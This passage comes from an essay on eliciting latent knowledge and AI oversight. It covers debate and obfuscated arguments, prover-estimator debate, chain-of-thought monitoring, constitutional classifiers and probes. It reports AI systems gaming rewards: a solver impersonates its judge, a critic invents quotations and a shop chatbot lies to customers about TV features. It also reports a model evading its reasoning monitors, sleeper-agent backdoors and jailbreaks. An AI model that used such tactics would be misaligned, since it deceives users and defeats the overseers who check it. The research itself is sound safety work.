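If a model correctly marks a summary as flawed, with a score of 0.9, but none of its critiques mention the flaw, it has detected a problem that it has not explained. This is a small, measurable example of the explanation gap.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But as models grew, their ability to describe flaws showed no clear trend of catching up with their ability to recognise them. The researchers took this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into words.

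These 2022 models had learned to imitate critiques written by people, and their training did not reward them for making a point understood. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google DeepMind experiment that did reward this. The experiment gave a model solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and trained it in two ways, both using the correct answers. One rewarded the model for classifying each solution correctly, and the other for bringing a separate, weaker judge model to the right verdict. The model learned to classify solutions with reasonable accuracy, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly.

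Kenton and colleagues warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable, so their difference does not measure the gap. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the model to learn from, or too hard to persuade. A competition problem almost always has a short argument for the right answer, and the model still had trouble conveying it. The result is evidence that explaining an answer can be much harder than recognising it, but it doesn't help settle whether some facts have no explanation that people can follow.

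### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles. The debaters argued over physics questions before judges, and the researchers changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to cheat. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers addressed this by saving a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement, so that the opponent could question a copy that didn't know how the debate had continued. This is easy with AI, but human debaters can only approximate it. Eventually the researchers encountered a trick they could not fix, called the obfuscated argument.

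Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that somebody made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding the two factors. The honest debater presents such a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater maintains that the number has no prime factors, picks some number *X* of a suitable size, and makes two claims:

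- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

At least one claim is false, and the honest debater knows it but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably choose a half that contains a factor could find the factor in about a thousand choices by repeatedly halving the range. The dishonest debater can also claim that some step in the honest proof must be wrong, though it is hard to know which.

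In the prime-counting game, Bob could always see which half contained the lie. Here he can't, so the only remaining method is to check steps roughly at random. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is faulty and the judge has time to check 20, the chance of finding the fault is 2 per cent. A judge who accepts any argument whose checked steps hold up would therefore accept this one 98 per cent of the time. To raise the chance of finding the fault to 90 per cent, the judge would have to check 900 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that a judge with time to check that many could drop the debate and check complete written proofs.

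Random checks work better on arguments that fail only when many steps are wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, 20 random checks would catch at least one of those errors nearly two-thirds of the time.

RSA-2048 is not a realistic threat, as Barnes and Christiano say themselves. The honest debater could explain that factoring large numbers is known to be hard, while the steps of a primality proof are easy, so that failing to find a mistake means something in one case and very little in the other. They thought the physics debates were worse, because there they saw no such difference. They also give a rough recipe for producing an obfuscated argument on almost any subject:

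1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Repeat the procedure for the new claim.

A debater who defends a wrong answer will eventually either end up arguing for a claim that happens to be true or have collected enough plausible false claims to support almost any conclusion.

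The judge cannot distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones are often long too. Small doubts also add up over a long argument, even a sound one. If the judge is 99 per cent confident in each of 100 steps, and the doubts are independent, the judge will be only 37 per cent confident that all the steps hold. The judge also cannot require the debater to give its real reasons. An expert may have reached the right answer through instincts formed over thousands of cases, and would have to build a different argument for a layperson.

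Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. In the theoretical model, the class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also use random numbers.

### Prover-estimator debate

One reply is to make the honest side write everything out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen (2024) designed debates in which the honest debater succeeds with a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to produce the full argument in a form that people could judge. In the software example, the programmer would need documentation complete enough to answer every plausible objection. If a model uses shortcuts learned from data to reach an answer in a thousand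 steps, and the argument written for people takes a billion, producing that argument may take too much computation.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras want to keep the short debates. In their protocol, Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*:

1. Alice gives an answer and breaks her case into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each claim a probability of being true. He has no other task.
3. Alice picks a claim and says that Bob's probability for it is wrong in a particular direction, too high or too low.
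4. They repeat the procedure with that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice now has to find the flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the older game Bob had to find the flaw in her argument. If she makes the two false claims about RSA-2048, Bob can give each a probability of about one half. Alice knows no more about the factors than he does, so she cannot say which probability is too high or too low, and Bob wins.

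Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results, *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that an honest prover who breaks the problem down in a stable way, into parts she can solve, can win against any estimator. Soundness means that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to hers, even if her argument is obfuscated. The theorems cover yes-or-no questions for which the right answer, whichever it is, has a proof that a procedure with access to human judgement could check in a limited time. They also assume that the estimator responds to a fixed prover, because his strategy is constructed by playing her against herself.

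"Stable" means that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Suppose Alice has a correct argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps, and Bob gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct. Alice can only object that each estimate is a tenth of a percentage point too low. But if the steps are independent, Bob's estimates give the whole argument only a 37 per cent chance of being correct, so Alice can lose even though she is right.

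Alice can avoid this by collecting separate pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Suppose she has eleven independent tests and needs only a majority to be sound. If Bob gives each test a 90 per cent chance of being sound, a majority is almost certain to be. If he lowers that to 80 per cent, the chance of a sound majority is still about 99 per cent. But if all eleven tests rely on the same faulty thermometer, they are not independent, and counting them separately is a mistake. The protocol does not check for this, so somebody has to establish independence by other means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that when Alice relies on voting, the protocol's safety depends on independence, as well as its usefulness.

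Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She thought the main difficulty was to avoid rejecting honest arguments that have the same structure as obfuscated ones, since a judge can always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She doubted that the protocol would let a judge accept the honest arguments in her original examples.

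Barnes would like a protocol that recognises when the debaters could easily find a flaw if there were one. She wrote that even this would not fully solve ELK, because models may know things that they cannot support with an argument people can understand. Irving agreed. Barnes mentioned one of Christiano's examples, a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translation. It might work out what a word means from slight regularities across millions of sentences. Its translation could be right even if the only evidence it could offer a judge was those millions of sentences.

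### Debate with human and AI judges in 2026

The theorems don't show how well ordinary people judge a debate between current models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Across their experiments, 507 people each judged one exchange. In the main debate experiment, people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not improve.

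The gain is real but easy to overrate. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After the debate, the judges were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, with accuracy rising from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their own statistical test does not support this. The best result, 65.3 per cent, came from groups of judges whose votes the researchers weighted. When AI models were the judges, debate helped in some settings and did harm in others.

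Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, and a critic agreed or disagreed with them. Debate clearly helped in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings is a small sample.

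They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In this setting, a judge gained from having one good objection to check, and there was no sign of the gradual narrowing-down that makes debate powerful in theory.

In both of these experiments the researchers prompted the debaters without training them to win, whereas Kenton and colleagues trained theirs. One copy of a model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. For comparison, they also trained the solver with the judge but no critic.

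Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language and inserted comments in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30 per cent of the way into training, it did this in about 90 per cent of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic made up about 45 per cent of the difference.

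This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a weak overseer during training, but it is less encouraging about explanations. Some critiques pointed to steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

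Guan and Hou (2026) describe a first attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*. They report that the training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and they blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what gradient descent can learn. But their models had only one billion parameters, and in a test without training, the estimator sometimes failed even to output a valid probability. The result is therefore little evidence about what capable models would do, though it does confirm that a theorem about the best strategy for a game does not guarantee that training will find that strategy.

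### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If this text always showed why a model chose a plan, people could read it instead of training a separate explainer.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to. Most of the evidence comes from tests with such instructions, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, but it still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading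 its chain of thought.

Changes in model design could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of *looped Transformers*, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without writing anything down. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

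Even complete and candid reasoning might not give the vault's owner the explanation they need. A planner could write, "I compared a million forecasts, and this one got the highest rating." That would be a true and complete account of its reasoning, but it would not mention the guard. The predictor's information about the guard is in its internal computation, which the planner never put into words. People should read written reasoning because it can reveal a bad plan if the model happened to reason about the harm in writing, but they cannot treat the lack of any mention of harm as evidence that a plan is safe.

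### Rejecting every plan without an explanation

Even if some harmful plans have no explanation that people can follow, the owner can still protect herself by refusing every plan whose explanation has not survived a challenge. This rule is stricter than refusing only the plans that look suspicious. It would remove many of the 180 plans in the earlier example that only make the diamond look safe, but it might also remove most of the 20 that protect it.

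How much the owner loses by refusing plans that nobody can explain to her depends on which good plans remain. If two of the 20 rely on ordinary locks and alarms, she can use one of those and lose little. She can also tell the search to look for plans with short explanations from the start. If all 20 rely on physics that nobody can explain to her, she is left with no plan. A thief may then take the diamond while she waits for a better explanation, so refusing is not automatically the safe choice.

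Barnes and Christiano think the losses would be large. They argue that human experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write down an argument, with every step open to checking, that would make a layperson equally confident. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify.

In medicine, such a rule would have excluded general anaesthetics such as ether. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and scientists still do not fully agree on how general anaesthetics produce unconsciousness. Doctors accepted them because patients woke up and recovered. That was reasonable because nobody had picked ether from a million substances for its ability to make patients look well. A good record is much weaker evidence for a plan that a search selected because its results look good. People could therefore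 keep relying on experience in cases like ether and apply the strict rule only to plans from a powerful search, but those are also the plans for which they most want the AI's help.

Competition also makes the rule hard to keep, as it would any costly solution to ELK.

### Testing whether followable arguments exist

Nobody has measured the share of a model's useful knowledge for which people could follow an argument, so both sides of this disagreement are guessing at it. Most experiments on debate cannot estimate it, because they use questions with fairly short justifications and researchers count a small improvement over a baseline as success. Irving thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer fewer, deeper experiments that test whether well-informed judges with time to engage reach the right answer very reliably.

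A better experiment would begin with knowledge that a model learned from data and that the researchers can verify independently. They could use translation from a language that none of the judges speak, and have a few fluent speakers check the translations. Suppose the model can tell right translations from wrong ones 95 per cent of the time. The researchers would then train debaters to convince the judges, and measure how close the judges' accuracy came to 95 per cent as the debaters got more training and the judges got more time.

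A low score could mean that no argument the judges can follow exists, or just that the debaters are bad at finding one. To tell which, the researchers would need a second set of questions that they know have good arguments. If the judges reached 95 per cent on those and stayed near 60 on the translations, however long everyone worked, this would be strong evidence that some of the model's knowledge cannot be conveyed by argument. It would not be proof, because a better debater might still succeed. If the judges kept improving on the translations, the dispute would be about how much work is needed.

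Jacob Pfau, another participant in the forum discussion, suggested questions that fall between these two kinds. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of theorem *X*, but the judge can't, and the debaters argue over whether the proof uses theorem *Y*. A dishonest debater can offer a different valid proof, so checking the logic is not enough. The honest debater has to explain why one proof is the more natural choice for a textbook, a kind of judgement that experts find hard to spell out.

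In any of these designs, the dishonest debater needs as much training as the honest one. Otherwise the judges might do well only because the dishonest debater hasn't learned to construct an obfuscated argument.

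## The view that a classifier's verdict is enough

A model that could tell right translations from wrong ones 95 per cent of the time would be useful even if it never convinced a judge about any of them. A publisher who only wanted to avoid printing bad translations could use the model's verdicts without its arguments. On the classifier view, people could likewise use a model's verdicts to reject harmful plans, even if the model couldn't explain to them why the plans were harmful.

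To refuse a plan, the vault's owner only needs to know that it is harmful, not how. An honest "no" when she asks whether the diamond would be safe is enough, so no debater has to break the harm into steps for her, and nobody can hide the answer in a thousand-step argument.

The view is most attractive when a plan is good but hard to explain. If the owner could trust a classifier's "yes", she could use any of the 20 plans that really protect the diamond, including those she would have to reject if she required an explanation. But a mistaken "yes" is more dangerous than a mistaken "no", because she could lose the diamond rather than just one good plan.

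### What plain questions could achieve

The SmartVault has only one diamond to protect, but an AI that ran a large company for decades would affect far more than a list of yes-or-no questions could cover, and people might lack the concepts to judge the results. Christiano and colleagues accept that "How good are the consequences of this action?" is far outside narrow elicitation, which covers only concrete questions that already mean something to the person asking. They still think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

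Their reason is that people can work out later what a good future would be, as long as AI systems keep them safe and leave them room to grow wiser. Whether people are safe in the meantime is usually a matter of fact. If it becomes unclear whether somebody is alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the model does not have to get borderline cases right.

The questions do have to go beyond what the camera shows. Suppose a forecast shows a family having dinner. The pictures might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a screen. The people at the table might be actors, lifelike machines, or the real family with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each case, somebody has had to work hard to make the scene look ordinary. The owner only has to learn that the family looks well for some reason other than being well.

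Asking about the past also helps when a category is vague. If an AI system assembles a strawberry from scratch, people may disagree about whether it is really a strawberry. They can ask instead whether it grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on, back to a plant that was alive before the system did anything unusual.

Christiano and colleagues sketch how such answers could guide a system whose plans reach far into the future:

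1. The AI system predicts what will happen to its owner over the next day under each action it is considering.
2. The owner asks plain questions about each predicted version of herself and picks the one she would most trust to decide on her behalf. If tomorrow's version has missed a meal in one future and eaten normally in the other, she will probably prefer the second.
3. That version makes the same kind of choice among the possible futures, and so does the next. The system has to predict these choices, because the later versions do not exist yet.
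4. After many rounds, the system takes the action that the last version likes best.

Nobody in this chain has to judge anything far beyond their own understanding, but small mistakes can add up. If each daily handover had a one in 10,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 31 per cent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair answer to the charge that the scheme is reckless, but it does not show that the chain will end well.

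The scheme also assumes that an AI system can keep people safe fairly easily while competing for influence on their behalf, and that it can roughly predict what later people would say. Christiano and colleagues think rough predictions would be enough, because a system can tell that people will not want to be powerless without knowing what else they will want. No plain question would detect slow manipulation, such as the paperclip advertisement, so that would still need a separate remedy. The sketch makes it plausible that narrow answers could achieve a lot if they are honest.

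### Classifiers trained on labelled outputs

The most familiar way to get a verdict is to train a model on examples labeled harmful or harmless, then have it label new ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to stop people from getting help with weapons from its Claude models.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that divides content into permitted and forbidden categories. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers to fit the categories, so nobody had to label each example by hand. They then made more examples by translating and rewording these. The classifier scores an answer after every *token*, a word or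 piece of a word, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

Such a classifier can flag harm that shows in the text it reads, but it is little use against plans that are harmful in the sense used here. The vault's forecasts show the same intact diamond in the good cases and the bad ones. The classifier could read the action sequences instead, but then people would have to label sequences they cannot follow.

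### Reporters that answer yes-or-no questions

A reporter can do better because it uses what the predictor has inferred, including things the video doesn't show. The owner can also ask the same reporter new questions, whereas a classifier with one label gives only one verdict.

To get labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest having a weak AI system operate the vault. Any tampering will then be clumsy, so people can understand everything that happens and label it correctly. The labels have to be extremely accurate, because a human simulator would copy every mistake and so fit them better than a direct translator. If training takes 10,000 examples, the error rate should be well below one in 10,000, and for a billion examples it may have to be near one in a billion.

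Christiano and colleagues see some hope here. Developers could penalise only the answers that people are confident are wrong. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a person might have misjudged a case, and drop the case if the person is no longer sure. Explanations can therefore be useful on the classifier view too, since they can help people label cases correctly even if people never see an explanation of the plan itself.

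A good reporter flags when people's explanation of something is false, but it may not flag interference with something they can't explain. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he answers "7". If tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards 7, the reporter may still attribute the answer to chance, because people had no better explanation that it could contradict. Now suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he answers "Paris". If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would normally recall this, the reporter would be plainly wrong to report that he answered from what he learned at school. A reporter also can't flag a fact that the predictor has missed, or one that nobody thinks to ask about.

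### Probes

When a neural network processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the *activations*. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the model's output. The simplest sort, a linear probe, computes

score = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*).

- **h** is the list of activations at one layer, for one token or averaged over several.
- **w** is a list of weights of the same length, which training sets.
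- **w** · **h** is the sum of the products that result from multiplying each activation by its weight.
- *b* is a single number, also set in training, that shifts the total up or down.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any total *z* into a score between 0 and 1.

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The developer chooses a threshold and flags anything above it. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes its activations anyway.

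A probe's labels usually apply to a whole text, so somebody has to decide how to combine the scores of thousands of tokens into one verdict. Averaging works badly on long texts. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, and the probe assigns a logit of 6 to each of the ten that ask for something harmful and −4 to each of the rest. The average logit is about −4, which gives the prompt a score of 0.02, although those ten tokens alone would score 0.998.

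*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99 per cent of the attacks in very long prompts. Using the highest running average instead reduced the misses to about 2 per cent, but the probe then flagged 14 per cent of harmless long prompts, because a long text gives a probe many chances to score high by accident. A more elaborate probe that used the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed 3 per cent of the attacks and flagged about 1 per cent of the harmless prompts.

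A probe could help with the SmartVault because two forecasts can look the same while the activations behind them differ. The labels used to train it also need not describe the harm in question. Researchers at Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models they had deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. They built linear probes from generic pairs of examples in which an assistant was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and answered "yes" in one example and "no" in the other. None of the pairs mentioned the trigger or the bad behaviour. When a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour was compared with a randomly chosen harmless case, the probes scored the misbehaviour higher more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers could measure this because they had planted the behaviour and knew when to expect it.

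A linear probe can only pick up information that a weighted sum of the activations reveals. It also responds to whatever separated the two groups of labelled examples, which may not be what the people who chose the examples intended.

### Classifiers trained on how things turned out

Sometimes people cannot judge a plan when they see it but can find out whether it works by waiting, or find out now at great expense. The landlord could lift the floorboards in a few test houses, or check the houses after three winters. Developers can train a classifier on such results and use it to judge new plans immediately and without great expense.

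Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show how much the timing of a judgement can matter. They trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop where only the chatbot could see the full details of three products. They scored each customer's outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid £800 when a £600 product would have done scored 0.75.

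When training rewarded the chatbot for the customer's rating at the end of the conversation, ratings rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. Liang and colleagues then showed the evaluator a simulated outcome of the purchase before the rating. With this change, ratings and real value both rose, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had 8K.

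A language model played the customers in training, but Liang and colleagues also ran a study with people, who got better results from the chatbot trained with hindsight and were more satisfied with it. The researchers argue that the simulated outcomes need not be accurate, as long as the chatbot cannot change them by what it tells the customer, because then it gains nothing by raising false hopes.

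The method works here because people eventually learn what happened to the television. A classifier trained this way can learn to flag harmful plans, but only from cases where the later or more expensive check reveals the harm. If the inspector and the camera both miss a plan's harm, its label will be wrong however long people wait. Waiting also doesn't help with the first plan that does irreparable damage.

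### Classifiers and probes in use

AI companies already rely on verdicts without reasons, mainly to stop *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In automated tests of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, Sharma and colleagues found that the guarded model refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. But the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of real traffic.

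Probes reduced the computation needed for classification. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Their better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the guarded model. The researchers had not tested the probes against people trying to get past them.

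Anthropic did such tests on the system that followed, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, where a probe and a larger classifier jointly judge them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1 per cent to running costs. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no single strategy that worked across all the forbidden questions. These are the company's own figures, from January 2026.

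Work by Kramár and colleagues informed how Google deployed probes in the public version of Gemini. They also recommend combining a probe with a language model. A very low probe score lets a request through, a very high one flags it, and the language model decides the cases in between. With about 8 per cent of requests going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either one alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe by itself cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

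These systems use little enough compute to meet ELK's requirement that a solution be competitive. But they guard against harms that people can already describe. Security experts can read a request and tell whether the user wants an attack or, say, an account of how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened. Even here, Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their labels are wrong. In the SmartVault, by contrast, the experts would have approved the harmful plan.

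### Explaining a plan and specifying a category

When a sniffer dog sits down beside a suitcase at an airport, the customs officer opens it. The dog can't explain which molecules it smelled, and the officer doesn't need to know. But the dog's trainers had to choose what it should look for, and a dog trained on explosives will walk past a suitcase full of ivory. The trainers hid samples for the dog to find, and before letting it work, they tested it on suitcases whose contents they knew.

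A classifier saves people from explaining each plan, but somebody still has to specify the category it checks for. A constitution does this with rules that people can read, argue about and change. Narrow questions take less work to specify, because it is much easier to say what it means for a diamond to be on a pedestal than to define harm. But they can miss harmful plans. For example, a plan that keeps the diamond in place by locking the night guard in an airless room would pass a check that only covers the diamond.

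Somebody also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, because training data can't settle that. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm about an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all requests are harmless and Google did not want to annoy the people making them. The vault's owner would probably want to count a missed attack more heavily, since she can always ask for another plan if a harmless one is rejected.

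The labels have to come from cases that people understand, which are not the cases that worry them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a miniature SmartVault. The vault is a list in a small computer program, and the diamond is an item on the list. A "protector" and a "robber" each carry out a few commands. Three checks then test whether the vault's contents are as shiny as a diamond, whether they are as hard as one, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints them. In one program, all three checks pass even though the robber has swapped the diamond for a rock. The rock is as hard as a diamond, and the protector has altered the other two checks so that they always pass.

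The researchers provide 5,000 "trusted" programs, simple enough that the checks are always right, and 20,000 "untrusted" ones, of which 2,000 fool all three checks. Anyone who trains a classifier sees the results of the checks but not the truth about the untrusted programs, which puts them in the same position as the vault's owner. Roger and colleagues wrote the programs and know where every diamond is, so unlike the owner, they can grade a classifier's verdicts on exactly the cases that its trainers could not label.

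Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the same obstacle in a related problem. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that they currently lack them. They write that the workarounds other researchers have proposed seem valuable but insufficient on their own. The owner's question is somewhat easier, because whether a diamond is on a pedestal does not depend on what a model intends. This helps her label the simple cases, but it does not help with a plan that looks perfect to everyone who could have checked it.

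Defenders of the classifier view therefore need to explain why people should believe a classifier's verdict on a plan they don't understand if the classifier has learned only from plans they do understand.

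## Whether a classifier trained on understood cases works on the others

Fitting the training data doesn't show that a reporter is honest, because a very different reporter fits the same data just as well. People would have a reason to believe the verdict if honest answers were the easiest for a reporter to learn. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already computed what will happen and the reporter only has to put it into words.

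### Two reporters with the same record

The two reporters are the direct translator, which answers from the predictor's own model of the world, and the human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the footage so far, the action sequence and the predicted video.

The table compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", assuming that the predictor itself is right about what happens.

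| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a photograph in front of the camera, and its edge shows | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a glass copy of a kind that raters regularly mistake for diamond | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |
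| The vault corrupts the camera through an effect nobody knows about, and the diamond is gone | No | Yes | None |
| A successful defence makes the picture flicker in a way that looks like tampering | Yes | No | None |

The two reporters agree wherever people label a case correctly, so ten million more cases like the top three would not distinguish them. They disagree about the glass copy, but people label that case incorrectly, so training on it favours the simulator. The owner wants a reporter for the cases in the last two rows, which have no labels because people can't judge them. A simulator would approve the harmful plan and reject a good one.

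Better-informed labellers don't remove the problem, because the reporter can simulate a person who knows everything the labellers know. This is true whether the owner's staff learn about every known flaw in the camera or learn about the transistor effect from AI-assisted science. Christiano and colleagues conclude that data alone won't be enough in the worst case, and that something else about the training has to favour the translator.

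### Breaking the tie

The usual way to favour one kind of model over another is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total = errors + λ × penalty

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose λ is 0.1, and a certain penalty is 30 for the translator and 60 for the simulator. If all the labels are right, neither reporter makes errors in training, so their totals are 3 and 6, and training should produce the translator. If two labels are wrong in the way the glass copy was, the translator's total rises to 5, which is still lower than the simulator's. With four such labels, the translator's total is 7, so training should produce the simulator instead.

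A penalty that favours the translator therefore also works when a few of the owner's labels are wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest a further safeguard. If a few examples determine which reporter training finds, those examples must have an unusually large influence on its answers where the two reporters disagree. Developers may be able to find them by measuring that influence, then relabel them more carefully or remove them. Because of such remedies, Christiano and colleagues worry less about wrong labels than about finding a penalty that works when every label is right.

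### Penalising complexity

A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think about the world, including everything they know about diamonds, thieves and cameras and how they reason from one to another, while a translator only needs a dictionary that shows where the predictor represents each human concept. The dictionary sounds much shorter, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. The developers could increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question.

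The counterexample is a predictor so large that the dictionary becomes longer than the model of human thought. Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three rules. Their imaginary predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of still, flickering and moving objects.

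One of these objects always moves diagonally at a steady speed. A simulator needs only a rule of that kind, which is about as long for an object of five cells as for one of five million. But a translator has to store the object's pattern to recognise it among the cells, and a pattern with a million times as many cells takes a million times as much space. In the example with λ, the simulator's penalty might stay at 60 while the translator's rose from 30 to 3,000.

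Christiano and colleagues concede that physics could not make the translation arbitrarily long, since the physical world has limited complexity. They also note that large neural networks already look complicated enough inside for the translation to be long.

### Penalising computation time

A simulator has to reason from the whole video as a person would, even to answer one question, while a translator can look up the result of reasoning the predictor has already done. Developers could therefore favour translators by penalising reporters for the time they take.

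This penalty has the same weakness if human reasoning about the training cases is easy to imitate. Suppose working out what a person would conclude from a video takes a million steps, however large the predictor is. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the translator has to consult one in a million of them, the translator needs ten million steps, so the penalty favors imitating the person.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty than about the one on complexity, because some human reasoning, such as working out what an encrypted message means, can't be imitated with little computation. If the training cases contained enough problems that the predictor had already solved and a simulator would have to solve again, the translator might continue to need less computation than the simulator as predictors grew. But the predictor must be able to solve these problems, and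 it probably couldn't decrypt the message either, so the translator would have no answer to look up. Nobody has described a set of training cases that would certainly work, and Christiano and colleagues leave this as a question for further research.

### Penalising inconsistency across inputs

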